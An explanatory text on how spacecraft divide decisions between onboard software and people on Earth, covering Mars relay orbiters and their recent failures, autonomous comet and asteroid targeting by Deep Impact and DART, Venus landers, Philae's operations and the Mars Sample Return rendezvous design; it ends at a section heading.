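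Of the terms in the response-time test, relays shorten the wait for contact and the time to send the data. They don't shorten the round trip at the speed of light or the hours that people need to decide, and storing data aboard an orbiter before forwarding it can add to the total. A relay therefore doesn't help a rover that starts to slide down a slope, because the rover has to react before a command could arrive from Earth.

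### The relay network in late 2026

Five orbiters relayed data for NASA's rovers until December 2025. Most are well past their planned lifetimes.

| Orbiter | Agency | Launched | Relay status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Odyssey | NASA | 2001 | Paused after a fault |
| Mars Express | European Space Agency | 2003 | Backup |
| Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter | NASA | 2005 | In service |
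| MAVEN | NASA | 2013 | Lost |
| Trace Gas Orbiter | European Space Agency | 2016 | In service |

MAVEN failed during a contact gap. On 6 December 2025 it made a routine pass behind Mars, and controllers never regained normal contact. They later recovered fragments of its signal from radio recordings. According to Space.com's *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.'* (2026), these showed that the spacecraft had come out from behind the planet in safe mode, spinning about 2.7 times a minute. Fault protection had evidently responded but had not stopped the spin. Dunn (2026) reports in *NASA declares its Mars Maven spacecraft dead after six months of silence* that the rotation disturbed the orbit and drained the batteries.

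Controllers sent commands to restart the computers, then had to pause for conjunction. They resumed in January, according to NASA's *MAVEN (Mars Atmosphere and Volatile Evolution)* (2026). The interruption probably made little difference if the batteries were already flat. In June, NASA announced that a review board had found the spacecraft beyond recovery.

Two unrelated faults then occurred in the network within a week. On 30 October 2026 Perseverance switched on its main UHF (ultra-high-frequency) radio, which it uses to reach the orbiters. The radio is meant to send regular pings to the rover's computer. *Perseverance Rover and Mars Odyssey Glitch Out at the Same Time* (Rabie, 2026) reports that 25 pings in a row failed to arrive, over about 100 seconds. Fault protection turned off the radio, switched to the spare and put the rover into safe mode. When engineers brought the rover out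 of safe mode, they found the spare transmitting at only about half its normal power and stopped using both radios.

Perseverance could still contact Earth directly through a separate antenna, but the link was so slow that engineers halted all science to leave room for diagnostic data. *Mars Guy Reports on Curiosity’s Desert Roses, Perseverance Communications Issues* (David, 2026) quotes a video commentator's view that the mission will be "seriously crippled" unless a relay radio works again.

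Mars Odyssey went into safe mode from 4 to 6 November because one of its reaction wheels had stopped. These wheels turn a spacecraft by speeding up or slowing down. Odyssey needs three, and one of its original four failed in 2013. Without a third working wheel, it would have to steer with thrusters, which the team estimates would use up its fuel in one or two months. The stalled wheel moved during one test. When NASA described both problems on 19 November, it hoped to return Odyssey to service by the end of the month.

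Perseverance's software and the people on Earth divided authority in the usual way. The software could switch from a silent radio to another within two minutes because engineers had foreseen that failure and the switch was easy to reverse. It had no authority to do more, and people on Earth took over the diagnosis. The rover could still steer itself and schedule its own day, but these abilities were of little use without a good way to send the results to Earth.

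### A replacement orbiter

Congress gave NASA $700 million for a Mars telecommunications orbiter in July 2025, five months before NASA lost MAVEN. On 1 September 2026, NASA chose Blue Origin to build, launch and operate the orbiter (Taveau, 2026, *NASA Selects Blue Origin as Mars Telecommunications Network Provider*). The Mars Telecommunications Network will start with this one spacecraft. Blue Origin must deliver the orbiter by 31 December 2028, and NASA expects it to be working at Mars by 2030.

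All the existing relays also make their own scientific observations, but the new one will mainly serve other missions (Wall, 2026, *Blue Origin wins $700 million contract to build NASA's next Mars orbiter*). It will use Blue Origin's Blue Ring design, which had not flown a full mission when NASA awarded the contract, although a prototype went to space in January 2025. The contract has a fixed price, so the company bears most of the risk of higher costs, but a late delivery could still affect the rovers.

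The losing bidder, Rocket Lab, announced on 11 September that it had protested the award to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal contracts. Wall's *Rocket Lab protests NASA's decision* (2026) reports the company's argument that choosing Blue Origin appears to break eligibility rules set by Congress. Space Daily's *In 2021, Blue Origin challenged NASA’s decision* (2026) cautions that a protest is a request for review, not evidence of wrongdoing. The office normally has 100 days to rule, so a decision could come as late as about 20 December.

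A future relay could also fly much higher than most of today's, in an areosynchronous orbit about 17,000 kilometres above Mars, where a satellite takes one sol to circle the planet. If it orbits above the equator, it stays over the same spot and can serve a rover on that side of the planet at any hour. The rover would no longer have to plan its day around short passes. But the signal must travel much farther than it does to a low orbiter, so the satellite needs a larger antenna to reach the same data rate.

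### Keeping contact through conjunction

An orbiter at Mars cannot prevent the conjunction gap, because from Earth it lies in almost the same direction as the planet. The alternatives are to use a signal that the Sun disturbs less or to route the signal around the Sun.

The disturbance from ionized gas is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the radio frequency, so raising the frequency from 8 to 32 gigahertz cuts it to about a sixteenth. This could shorten the pause but not remove it, because the Sun's disc still blocks the signal.

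Laser light has a far higher frequency than radio, so the gas around the Sun barely affects it. Lasers can also carry a lot of data. In June 2024, a NASA experiment aboard the Psyche asteroid probe sent 6.25 megabits per second from 390 million kilometres, close to Mars's greatest distance from Earth. But near conjunction, a telescope receiving a laser signal from Mars has to point almost at the Sun, whose glare can drown out the signal and whose heat can damage the equipment. Optical links could therefore increase the data rate for most of the year but still be unusable in the weeks around conjunction.

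A relay far from the line between the two planets would solve the geometry. Suppose it shares Earth's orbit but travels 60 degrees ahead. At conjunction it is one astronomical unit from Earth, and its distance from Mars, taking the average size of Mars's orbit, is

√(1² + 1.52² + 1 × 1.52) ≈ 2.2 units

The full path is 3.2 astronomical units instead of 2.5, so a command takes nearly 27 minutes instead of 21. But the signal stays at least about 0.6 astronomical units (90 million kilometres) from the Sun.

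A 3-metre receiving antenna on the relay has less than a hundredth of the area of a 34-metre dish on Earth, so the data rate would be low unless the relay were very large or used lasers. A slow link would still be enough for commands and health reports. No space agency has launched such a relay, and robotic missions alone hardly justify one because conjunction affects only 2% to 3% of their time. The case for one would be much stronger with a crew on Mars.

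### Links or autonomy

In November 2026, Perseverance sat idle because of two radios, even though its software allowed it to do more without people than any earlier rover. This supports spending on communication links. New orbiters also help every vehicle on the surface, including old ones whose computers could not run more advanced software. They also let people keep making decisions they are reluctant to leave to a rover. If the next radio pass is always available, a rover can stop at something unexpected and wait for instructions.

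How often a rover can ask Earth for a decision depends mostly on how quickly people answer. Suppose a rover works for 10 hours each sol and has continuous contact, with a round-trip signal time of 40 minutes. If planners on Earth need the five hours that Perseverance's mission plan allowed for each planning cycle, the rover can complete only one exchange in its working day. If they can decide in an hour, it can complete six. A better link therefore helps much more when planning on Earth is also faster.

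Advocates of autonomy can point to this bottleneck. The Onboard Planner made Perseverance more productive without a new spacecraft, and other missions can reuse some of its methods. Programs similar to AEGIS could also reduce the need for a fast link by ranking data on board and sending the most useful part first. A relay network at Mars does not help a probe at Titan or Europa, where each mission would need its own orbiter.

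Ars Technica's *One Mars spacecraft, two senators, and a cloud of questions* also criticizes the new orbiter's price as high for a relatively straightforward spacecraft, but says nobody disputes the need for a new relay. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, which it describes as NASA's best, has been at Mars for 20 years.

For now, a replacement relay orbiter at Mars looks like a better purchase than onboard software. One more orbiter failure could sharply reduce the data the rovers send to Earth, and no software can make up for that. The case for a second or third new orbiter is weaker, because extra contact adds little until planners can use it. After the first replacement, onboard software probably offers more science for the money, especially if it makes good use of the hours when people on Earth are still deciding what the rovers should do.

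## Venus, comets and asteroids: events too short for a reply from Earth

A probe minutes from hitting a comet, or a lander heating up on the surface of Venus, cannot stop and wait for the next radio pass as a Mars rover can. Engineers have moved decisions on board for only some of these events. Two NASA spacecraft steered themselves into their targets, but landers on Venus followed timetables written on Earth. People kept deciding what the comet lander Philae should do next, even though it had only about 60 hours of battery power.

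### Navigation by camera on Deep Space 1

Navigators on Earth locate a spacecraft mainly by timing its radio signals and measuring shifts in their frequency. This is less useful for hitting a comet, because the comet's own position may be uncertain by many kilometres. A camera on the spacecraft shows directly where the target is, but each correction takes hours if people on Earth have to analyse the pictures.

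Deep Space 1, the probe that carried the Remote Agent in 1999, also tested a program called AutoNav that analysed pictures on board. During the cruise, AutoNav photographed asteroids against background stars and worked out the spacecraft's position from the asteroids' apparent directions. It then adjusted the engine's thrust to keep the spacecraft on course.

AutoNav first tried to follow a target at close range in July 1999, when Deep Space 1 flew past the asteroid Braille. The asteroid looked much fainter than engineers had expected, AutoNav failed to lock on, and the camera missed the closest views. In September 2001, AutoNav successfully kept the nucleus (the solid core) of comet Borrelly in view. It only had to track the target in both flybys, so the main risk was lost pictures. NASA's next comet mission to use AutoNav for steering could miss the comet altogether if the system made a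 mistake.

### How Deep Impact found its target

Deep Impact consisted of two joined spacecraft, which separated a day before the impact on 4 July 2005. The 370-kilogram impactor was to hit comet Tempel 1 while the other craft watched from more than 8,000 kilometres away. About 14 minutes later, the second craft would pass the comet at a distance of about 500 kilometres. *Deep Impact Comet Encounter*, by Wissler, Rocca and Kubitschek, gives the comet's distance from Earth at impact as 0.894 astronomical units. A signal therefore took about 15 minutes to make the round trip, and the impactor covered some 9,000 kilometres in that time.

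The last correction that navigators on Earth made before separation left the impactor with an aiming error of only one or two kilometres, against an allowance of 30. But the impactor had to hit a sunlit spot that the other craft could see. The navigators did not know the comet's exact shape, and part of the side facing the impactor would be in shadow.

The method appears in Mastrodemos, Kubitschek and Synnott's *Autonomous Navigation for the Deep Impact Mission Encounter with Comet Tempel 1*. During the final two hours, the impactor's computer worked through these steps:

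1. It took a picture of the comet every 15 seconds.
2. It discarded pixels dimmer than 35% of the peak brightness, to remove the glowing dust around the nucleus.
3. It averaged the positions of the remaining pixels, weighted by their brightness. Engineers call this centroiding.
4. Once a minute, it calculated the path that best fitted the last 20 minutes of measurements, or 80 pictures.
5. At three set times, it predicted how far it would miss its aim point if it did nothing more, and fired its thrusters to correct the error.

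If pixel *i* has brightness *I* and horizontal position *x*, the horizontal centre of brightness in step 3 is

x(centre) = Σ Iᵢxᵢ / Σ Iᵢ

and the same sum with vertical positions gives the other coordinate. The correction in step 5 is roughly

sideways change in speed = predicted miss / time left

Correcting a predicted 6-kilometre miss takes a velocity change of 1 metre per second if the spacecraft manoeuvres 100 minutes before impact, but 10 metres per second if it manoeuvres 10 minutes before.

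Aiming at the centre of brightness is risky if the comet has an awkward shape, because the centre can fall in shadow. Before the last burn, a program called Scene Analysis looked for a better spot. Around each candidate pixel it drew a circle as large as the expected targeting error, and it rejected the pixel if too much of the circle lay off the nucleus. It then chose the pixel whose circle contained the most sunlit surface. It broke ties by favouring circles with less empty space, then spots clearly visible from the other craft. If no pixel qualified, the impactor would aim at the centre of brightness.

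In simulations with an extremely rugged comet, aiming at the centre of brightness produced a sunlit impact 65% of the time. Scene Analysis raised this to 97%. For a smoother comet like Halley, both methods succeeded more than 99% of the time.

*Impactor Spacecraft Encounter Sequence Design for the Deep Impact Mission* (Kubitschek, 2005) lists the three burns as flown. The table's last column gives each change in speed multiplied by the time left.

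| Time before impact | Change in speed | Shift at the comet |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 1.27 m/s | 6.9 km |
| 35 minutes | 2.26 m/s | 4.7 km |
| 12.5 minutes | 2.29 m/s | 1.7 km |

According to the caption to JPL's *A Cyber-Astronaut's Final Moves* (2005), the impactor would have missed the nucleus with no burns or with only the first. The second burn put it on course to hit, and the third moved the aim point to the final site. In the Space.com report *Bullseye*, deputy project manager Kuyer Patel recalled that confidence "just went sky high" after the first burn, which had shown that the thrusters worked, even though the impactor was still going to miss.

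People on Earth could not have chosen the final site from the picture used for Scene Analysis, which the impactor took 16 minutes before impact. Even if they had decided instantly, their reply would have arrived with about a minute left. Moving the aim point by 1.7 kilometres would then have required a change in velocity of about 25 metres per second. At the rate of the first burn, which lasted 21.5 seconds, the thrusters would have needed seven minutes to produce that change.

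### What people still controlled

Mastrodemos and colleagues classify Deep Impact's software as "scripted autonomy". A command sequence set the times for pictures and burns, and AutoNav supplied the direction and size of each burn. People had written the rules for ranking impact sites. The software could choose a spot on the comet, but it could not put another aim ahead of a sunlit impact.

The ground team left some choices until shortly before impact. Nobody knew exactly how bright the nucleus would be, so engineers loaded separate imaging sequences for a normal, a bright and a dim comet. According to Kubitschek, the team chose the normal set at a meeting 30 hours before impact and could have switched until three hours before.

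When engineers wrote the sequences, they knew the time of impact only to within three minutes, but the observing spacecraft had to start its fastest imaging within about three seconds of the right time. They therefore let AutoNav adjust the start time. Wissler and colleagues report that AutoNav shifted it by only about one second, because navigators on Earth had by then predicted the impact so accurately.

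The team's plan reduced fault protection in stages as the comet approached. Two hours before impact, it disabled safe mode on the observing spacecraft because recovery would have taken too long. Seven minutes before impact, it left only low-level hardware protection and computer restarts active. If a fault interrupted the main sequence, the software could restart it from a marked point without waiting for commands from Earth.

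Engineers tested the watching craft's encounter 346 times, for more than 6,000 hours in total. They also had AutoNav track Saturn during the cruise and pick an impact site on it. These tests and the flights of Deep Space 1 gave the team considerable evidence that the software worked. But the team still did not know the comet's shape and would have only one attempt.

### DART and a target that appeared late

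NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) had a much smaller target, an asteroid called Dimorphos that is about 151 metres across. The spacecraft was meant to hit Dimorphos and change its orbit around the larger asteroid Didymos. Engineers on Earth navigated DART most of the way. Its camera first detected Didymos 61 days before impact, and for the final month it took a set of navigation pictures for them every five hours.

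Bellerose, Bhaskaran and colleagues (2023), in *Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART)*, write that DART would have missed if it had relied on what astronomers knew about the asteroids' orbit before launch. The navigators had to deliver the spacecraft with an uncertainty of less than 15 kilometres (one standard deviation). That limit was tight enough to start the final approach, but it was about a hundred times the width of Dimorphos.

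On 26 September 2022, four hours and five minutes before impact, a program called SMART Nav took over. Rehm, in *SMART Nav*, describes a cycle that repeated about once a second:

- Find separate patches of light in the newest picture and calculate the centre of each.
- Decide which patches are asteroids and select the smaller asteroid.
- Predict where it will be relative to the spacecraft's course.
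- Decide whether a correction is worth the fuel, and fire the thrusters if it is.

For most of the approach, Dimorphos was too faint or too close to Didymos for the camera to pick out, so the software aimed at Didymos first. Daly, Ernst and colleagues (2023), in *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense*, report that the software detected Dimorphos 73 minutes before impact and started steering towards it 50 minutes before impact. The spacecraft stopped manoeuvring 2.5 minutes before impact so that vibration would not blur the last pictures.

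SMART Nav could have fired the thrusters earlier to stay on course for Didymos, but in flight it did not need to. Chen, Jensenius and colleagues report in *NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) SMART Nav* that the system made no manoeuvre until it had locked on to Dimorphos, as in about 14% of their simulations. It then manoeuvred for a total of 28 minutes and 48 seconds.

DART hit about 25 metres from the centre of the asteroid's outline, but less than 2 metres from the centre of its sunlit part. The second distance is a fairer measure of the steering because the software could aim only at what was visible to the camera.

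### Was the signal delay really too long?

Bellerose and colleagues give a distance of 10 million kilometres for the collision. A signal needed 33 seconds to cover it, so

round-trip time = 2 × 10,000,000 km / 300,000 km/s ≈ 67 s

distance covered = 6.14 km/s × 67 s ≈ 410 km

DART would have travelled 2,700 times the width of its target between taking a picture and receiving a reply from Earth. (Rehm gives a round trip of 1.5 minutes, which makes the distance about 550 kilometres.) A delay of only about half a minute each way therefore made manual steering impractical.

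Signal delay was only part of the reason SMART Nav had to be on board. Signals could have made about 60 round trips between the first sight of Dimorphos and the end of manoeuvring. But Bellerose and colleagues note that ground navigation usually takes a few hours of processing, so one normal cycle would not have finished before the crash.

DART's weak thrusters made lost time costly. Rehm puts its acceleration during the approach at about one ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity, or 0.001 metres per second squared. Constant thrust for a time *t* can move the point of impact by at most

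shift = ½ × acceleration × t²

DART could shift its impact point by about 4.4 kilometres with 50 minutes left, but by only 180 metres with 10 minutes left. The asteroids Didymos and Dimorphos were about 1.2 kilometres apart. If DART had still been heading for the centre of Didymos 25 minutes before impact, it might have been unable to reach the centre of Dimorphos.

In principle, a computer on Earth could have run the same program and sent the commands back with a lag of just over a minute, because DART was already transmitting a picture every second. Running the program on the spacecraft removed the risk that a brief loss of contact would interrupt the steering. Automating the calculation was more important for DART than where the computer was, whereas Deep Impact's last burn required the computer to be on board.

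Human controllers still compared live data with their simulations, and Rehm reports that they could have taken over until half an hour before impact. The mission had no alternative plan if DART missed.

### Authority for untried software

DART is better evidence than Deep Impact on whether onboard authority expands because of necessity or trust. Deep Impact used AutoNav, which had already flown. DART's SMART Nav was new, yet NASA let it control the part of the mission that everything else depended on.

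The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which built DART, had decades of experience with guided missiles, which involve some similar mathematics. Before launch, one engineer estimated that the team had simulated the final approach between 10,000 and 20,000 times. Early versions often missed. The team also tested simulated asteroids shaped like dog bones and rubber ducks, and fixed the failures it found.

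Tests continued in space. *NASA's DART SMART Nav* (Chen, Jensenius and Ericksen, 2023) describes how the team repeatedly tested parts of the system on the spacecraft, updated the simulation to match, and adjusted the software before the next test. One exercise tested the software on Jupiter's moon Europa as it emerged from behind the planet, much as Dimorphos would later emerge near Didymos.

NASA trusted the software that controlled DART because the team had tested it for this mission, and the team ran those tests because it needed the software. An error could have wasted the mission, but NASA was not risking a spacecraft it hoped to keep, since DART would be destroyed even if everything worked. An agency might be slower to give similar software control of a rendezvous with a valuable sample container.

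### Landers on Venus

The surface of Venus is about 460°C, and the atmospheric pressure there is roughly 90 times that at sea level on Earth. A lander survives only until heat gets through its insulation. The Soviet Union's Venera 7 sent data from the surface for 23 minutes in 1970. Venera 13 holds the record with 127 minutes in 1982, although it was designed to last only 32.

Those lifetimes were longer than the signal delay. When Venera 13 landed, Venus was about 0.46 astronomical units from Earth, so a round trip took nearly eight minutes. If people had decided instantly, they could have completed four exchanges during the planned 32 minutes. Discussing the first pictures could have taken most of that time.

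Engineers avoided the problem by fixing the work in advance. The lander touched down, scanned its surroundings with cameras, drilled into the ground and analysed a sample. It could not move to another rock, and its few instruments all had obvious jobs, so there was little to decide on board. The lander mainly had to start each step at the right moment, and a timer or a simple sensor could trigger that.

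Two failures show the weakness of this approach. Venera 14 carried a spring-loaded arm to measure how firm the soil was, but the arm came down on a lens cap the lander had just ejected and measured the cap instead. In June 1985, a jolt set off the Vega 1 lander's surface experiments while it was still almost 20 kilometres up, which ruined its soil analysis. Its twin, Vega 2, completed the same analysis and transmitted from the surface for 56 minutes.

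Better checks could have prevented the Vega 1 failure without giving the lander any choice of goals. For example, software could have required both a jolt and the expected surface pressure before starting the drill. Better checks would not have been enough for Venera 14, which needed a way to recognise the lens cap and an arm that could reach another spot.

NASA's planned DAVINCI probe would also follow a prepared timeline. It is designed to fall through the atmosphere for about an hour, measuring gases, temperature and pressure and photographing Alpha Regio, a mountainous region. The spacecraft that carried it to Venus would relay the data. The probe might survive another 17 or 18 minutes on the ground, but its main goals don't depend on that. A falling probe passes each altitude only once, so waiting for instructions would lose measurements.

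NASA selected DAVINCI in 2021 for a launch around 2029, which has since slipped into the early 2030s. In its budget request for 2026, the White House proposed cancelling the mission to save money, not because of any difficulty in running it without help from Earth. In January 2026, Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to NASA's science programmes.

### Philae's landing

Philae, a small lander with ten instruments, had to make more decisions on board and had more time for them. The European Space Agency (ESA) sent it to comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko on the Rosetta probe, which also relayed the lander's signals. A message from the comet took about half an hour to reach Earth, so a reply took about an hour to arrive.

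The evening before Philae's landing on 12 November 2014, the gas tank of its small thruster apparently failed to open. The thruster was meant to press Philae against the surface, because the comet's gravity was too weak to hold it firmly. Ulamec, Fantinati and colleagues (2015) report in *Rosetta Lander* that the team went ahead anyway because it had not listed this fault as a reason to stop.

After a seven-hour descent, Philae detected the ground, and its software immediately commanded two harpoons to fire and anchor it. They did not fire, and the thruster did not work either. Philae bounced for about two hours, touched the surface three more times and came to rest on its side in a shaded hollow, roughly a kilometre from the planned site.

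Meanwhile, the lander's first experiments continued because, according to ESA, engineers had preloaded all the scientific work for the descent and the first ten hours after touchdown. The timetable did not allow for a bounce, so some of the measurements were unplanned. A camera took a blurred picture in mid-bounce, and the gas analysers apparently sampled dust that the first touchdown had thrown up.

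### Reordering the experiments from Earth

Battery energy limited how long the Philae lander could work on the comet. Moussi, Fronton and colleagues (2015), in *Philae*, put the main battery's expected energy at about 1,350 watt-hours and calculate that using an extra 66 watt-hours during the descent would shorten surface work by three hours. This implies an average use of 22 watts, so an hour spent waiting for a reply would use roughly 22 watt-hours. The planners decided that the schedule could not include any idle time for discussion.

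Philae's planners divided its work into blocks. The first started automatically at touchdown. Each later block began with a hold point, a planned stop that Philae could not pass without a command from Earth. While one block ran, people on Earth could study the results and decide on the next. They could also change the order of the blocks and adjust some of their contents.

The team prepared one spare two-hour block containing only measurements that needed no moving parts and little energy. They could repeat this "safe block" whenever the lander's condition was unclear, and preparing it turned out to be one of the most useful decisions of the mission.

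ESA's *Philae's first science sequence* (2014) set out the planned timetable, and ESA's *Philae's adapted first science sequence* (2015) shows what actually ran. Drilling should have come soon after landing. But drilling could have shifted or tipped an unanchored lander, so the team postponed it. Contact with Philae was possible only when Rosetta was above its horizon, with gaps of about ten hours between the later contacts. Ulamec and colleagues describe the resulting decisions:

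| Contact, in universal time | What the ground ordered |
|---|---|
| 13 November, 05:33–09:30 | A panorama, then the safe block instead of drilling |
| 13 November, 19:27–23:09 | A hammering probe and an instrument to measure chemical elements |
| 14 November, 09:01–11:49 | Drilling, with one gas analyser instead of two |
| 14–15 November, 21:47–00:09 | A turn towards the Sun, a final gas analysis, pictures and radio measurements |

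The team became more willing to take risks between the first two of these contacts. Philae's solar panels received only about an hour and a half of sunlight in each 12.4-hour comet day and generated around 2.9 watt-hours, far too little to recharge the second battery. Since the lander would soon shut down anyway, protecting it made less sense, and the team decided to try to use every instrument.

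The battery ran out at 00:08 on 15 November, almost 64 hours after Philae had separated from Rosetta. All ten instruments had operated at least once, but the drill failed to deliver a sample because of the lander's position, and the instrument for measuring chemical elements was too far from the surface. The final turn was meant to improve Philae's chances of waking up later. The lander made contact again in June 2015, but the link was too unreliable for normal science to resume.

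### What an onboard planner could have gained

Philae repeated the safe block four times while people analysed its condition. That took eight hours, or about 14% of the time between first touchdown and shutdown. An onboard planner might have used some of those hours for more valuable experiments. It could also have reacted to results between contacts, for example by checking whether the drill had collected a sample before using energy to heat it.

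Some of the necessary reasoning was simple. Software could have measured the power from the solar panels, calculated that the battery would never recharge, and switched to a list of riskier experiments. Engineers could have written that rule before the landing if they had foreseen the situation.

But the gain would probably have been less than eight hours of extra science. The repeated measurements had some value, and they used less energy than drilling. The planner would also have lacked important information. Moussi and colleagues note that Philae could not measure the charge left in its main battery. Working out the lander's position took pictures, solar-panel readings and a lot of human interpretation. A planner that got the position wrong and started the drill early could have ended the mission with most of the experiments still to do.

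In hindsight, a modest onboard planner looks like the best option. It could have scheduled low-risk work between contacts and skipped steps that had become pointless, but left the first use of the drill and hammer to people. Controllers had contact roughly twice a day, so they could make the few decisions that required judgement. A battery-powered lander on an icy moon might give them fewer opportunities to do so.

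### Reactions, timetables and choices between goals

The length of the delay is a poor guide to how much these spacecraft were allowed to decide on their own. DART could get a reply from Earth in about a minute, yet it steered itself for hours. A reply took an hour to reach Philae, and people made every major change to its plan.

The type of decision explains the difference better. Deep Impact and DART needed fast reactions toward a fixed goal. Engineers could define success as a distance from an aim point and test the software against thousands of simulated approaches. The Venus landers needed even less decision-making on board, because a fixed timetable covered nearly everything they could do.

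Philae's team had to decide whether a soil sample was worth the risk of tipping the lander over, and whether to use the remaining energy on one gas analyser or split it between two. The answers depended on how much scientists valued each result, which changed once the team knew that the battery would not recharge. Software can make such choices if people give it priorities in advance, as Perseverance's planner does with optional activities, but none of these missions used this approach for decisions that could end the mission.

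Engineers did not necessarily consider such software and reject it. Philae, launched in 2004, had very limited memory, and the Venera landers were far older. But even on DART, which had a newer computer and ambitious software, people fixed the goal completely. Its SMART Nav software had to work out which patch of light was Dimorphos, but it was not allowed to target Didymos instead, although Didymos would have been much easier to hit.

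## Capturing a sample container in Mars orbit

Airbus designed the Earth Return Orbiter for the European Space Agency (ESA) to catch a container of Martian rock in orbit around Mars. Like DART, the orbiter would have had to find a small target with a camera and steer itself there. But DART hit its target at 6 kilometres per second, whereas the orbiter would have arrived at a few centimetres per second and could have stopped several times on the way. Airbus therefore gave the software full control of the steering but had people on Earth decide whether to move closer. The design shows what engineers and agencies were willing to delegate, but it was never tested in flight because governments cancelled the mission in 2026.

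The orbiter was Europe's main contribution to Mars Sample Return, a joint programme with NASA. Perseverance is collecting samples in sealed tubes. A later lander would have loaded up to 30 tubes into a container and launched it on a small rocket. The orbiter would have caught the container in a NASA-built capture system and carried it to Earth. It would have been the first spacecraft to capture an object in orbit around another planet, according to ESA's *Earth Return Orbiter*.

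### Finding the container from Earth

The container has no radio, lights or thrusters. Kanani, Marchand and colleagues (2023), in *MSR-ERO Rendezvous Navigation Sensors and Image Processing*, give its width as about 20 centimetres and require the orbiter's camera to detect it from up to 1,500 kilometres. The camera's view is 4.5 degrees (0.0785 radians) wide and about 1,020 pixels across. At the maximum distance, one pixel covers

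1,500 km × 0.0785 / 1,020 ≈ 115 m

The container is less than a five-hundredth as wide as that, so it appears as a faint dot among stars.

The rocket cannot place the container very precisely. Olikara, Martin-Mur and colleagues (2024), in *Target Detection and Orbit Determination for Mars Sample Return*, allow for average altitudes from 330 to 500 kilometres. Their search starts with the rocket's upper stage, which is bigger, carries a radio beacon and releases the container into nearly the same orbit:

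1. The orbiter circles Mars at 305 kilometres. Every ten minutes it takes a burst of 20 pictures, which people analyse on Earth.
2. Analysts flip through each burst and look for a dot that moves, which is how astronomers discovered Pluto. Alternatively, software shifts the pictures to match a guessed motion and adds them together. If the guess is right, a faint object becomes bright enough to see.
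3. Engineers calculate the upper stage's orbit. In simulations of a difficult case, 99% of runs reached the required accuracy within 8.3 days from pictures alone, or 5.5 days with the beacon as well.
4. The orbiter moves to an orbit about 30 kilometres lower and searches for the container itself.

A lower orbit is faster, so the orbiter repeatedly overtakes the container. If *T* is the time for one revolution, *a* is the orbit's average radius and *Δa* is the difference in height, then

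time between passes ≈ T × 2a / (3Δa)

With a two-hour revolution, a radius of 3,800 kilometres and a difference of 30 kilometres, one pass takes about seven days. Olikara and colleagues allow 15 days for the search, enough for two passes. One detection would cut the uncertainty in the orbit's average radius from several kilometres to about 10 metres. The container's position could then be predicted to within about one camera field of view for the next two weeks.

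People on the ground are involved throughout this phase, and the communication delay hardly matters. The container's orbit should last at least ten years, so they can spend days debating whether a dot in an image is a real object.

### How a camera can measure distance

Onboard software takes over the steering once the orbiter has reached the container's orbit and is tens of kilometres away from it. The two Airbus papers give different starting distances. Falcoz, Blanc-Paques and colleagues, in *Guidance, Navigation & Control on-board architecture for Mars Sample Return Rendezvous & Capture*, choose 30 kilometres and expect errors and drift to put the actual distance between 20 and 40. Kanani and colleagues give roughly 50 kilometres in one part of their paper and typically 40 in another.

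The container is easier to pick out if the orbiter starts closer. Falcoz and colleagues estimate that about 140 stars would cross the camera's view at 30 kilometres, compared with almost 450 at 60 kilometres, where the container is fainter and the camera has to be more sensitive. Masks that hide the stars would cover 20% of the view at 30 kilometres and 40% at 60 kilometres. Engineers on Earth would send the stars' directions to the orbiter, which would work out which pixels to mask. The orbiter would then not need to store a huge star catalogue.

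The camera also discards faulty pixels and removes flashes caused by protons, which rarely appear in the same place in two successive pictures. It then calculates the centre of the remaining light, much as AutoNav did for Deep Impact.

The camera measures the container's direction but not its distance, so engineers call the method angles-only navigation. It would record the same directions for a container 20 kilometres away drifting sideways at 1 centimetre per second as for one 40 kilometres away drifting at 2 centimetres per second. Over such short distances, both paths fit the equations of motion almost equally well, so taking more pictures barely helps if the orbiter coasts.

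The orbiter can settle the question by firing its thrusters. The software knows roughly how far the burn should move the orbiter sideways, and it compares that distance with the change in the container's direction:

range ≈ sideways displacement / change in angle (in radians)

For example, a push of 0.1 metres per second towards or away from Mars puts the orbiter, half an hour later, about 110 metres from where it would otherwise have been. This changes the direction from the orbiter to the container by 0.0055 radians if the container is 20 kilometres away, and by half as much if it is 40 kilometres away. Kanani and colleagues found in preliminary simulations that the camera's random error was below 0.00002 radians, small enough to distinguish the two distances easily.

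The camera can take useful measurements for only about 39% of each orbit, or roughly 45 minutes, because the container must be in sunlight and the camera cannot point too close to the Sun. The software has to predict the container's motion the rest of the time. Mars's gravity is uneven, especially around the volcano Olympus Mons, so the prediction needs a detailed gravity model.

### From 30 kilometres to capture

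Falcoz and colleagues divide the orbiter's approach into legs, with hold points at the start and at 5 kilometres, 1 kilometre and 400 metres, and a last station-keeping point at 60 metres. Kanani and colleagues put the last station-keeping point at 100 metres.

| Leg | How the orbiter moves | Protection against collision |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 km to 5 km | Drifts after a push along its orbit, with one correction | Escape manoeuvre ready |
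| 5 km to 1 km | Makes several pushes towards or away from Mars | The path itself |
| 1 km to 400 m | Makes one such push and loops near the container | The path itself |
| 400 m to 60 m | Makes two such pushes | Escape manoeuvre ready |
| 60 m to 1.2 m | Flies straight at 2–5 cm per second | Escape manoeuvre ready |
| 1.2 m to capture | Drifts freely | None |

Engineers call a path passively safe if the spacecraft will miss its target even when its engines stop working. Small differences in height make this possible at the hold points. In one revolution, a spacecraft in a slightly lower orbit moves ahead of a higher one by

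gain per revolution ≈ 3π × difference in height

An orbiter flying 10 metres lower than the container gains about 94 metres on it per revolution, or a little over a kilometre per day. A slightly lower orbit therefore carries the orbiter slowly away from the container if it is waiting ahead, and a slightly higher orbit does the same if it is waiting behind. If the orbiter breaks down while holding in either of these orbits, the gap widens.

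Pushes towards or away from Mars add protection while the orbiter is moving. Such a push barely changes the length of a revolution, so the orbiter swings forward or backward along the orbit and returns to about where it started. Half a revolution after the push, it has moved by

distance ≈ 2 × T × change in speed / π

Changing the orbiter's velocity by 0.22 metres per second moves it about a kilometre in an hour, and a second burn stops it there. If the second burn fails, the orbiter loops back. On the long first leg, a burn along the orbit instead starts a continuous drift towards the container. If the stopping burn failed, the orbiter could eventually hit the container, so the software prepares an escape manoeuvre before the orbiter sets off.

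### Switching to lidar

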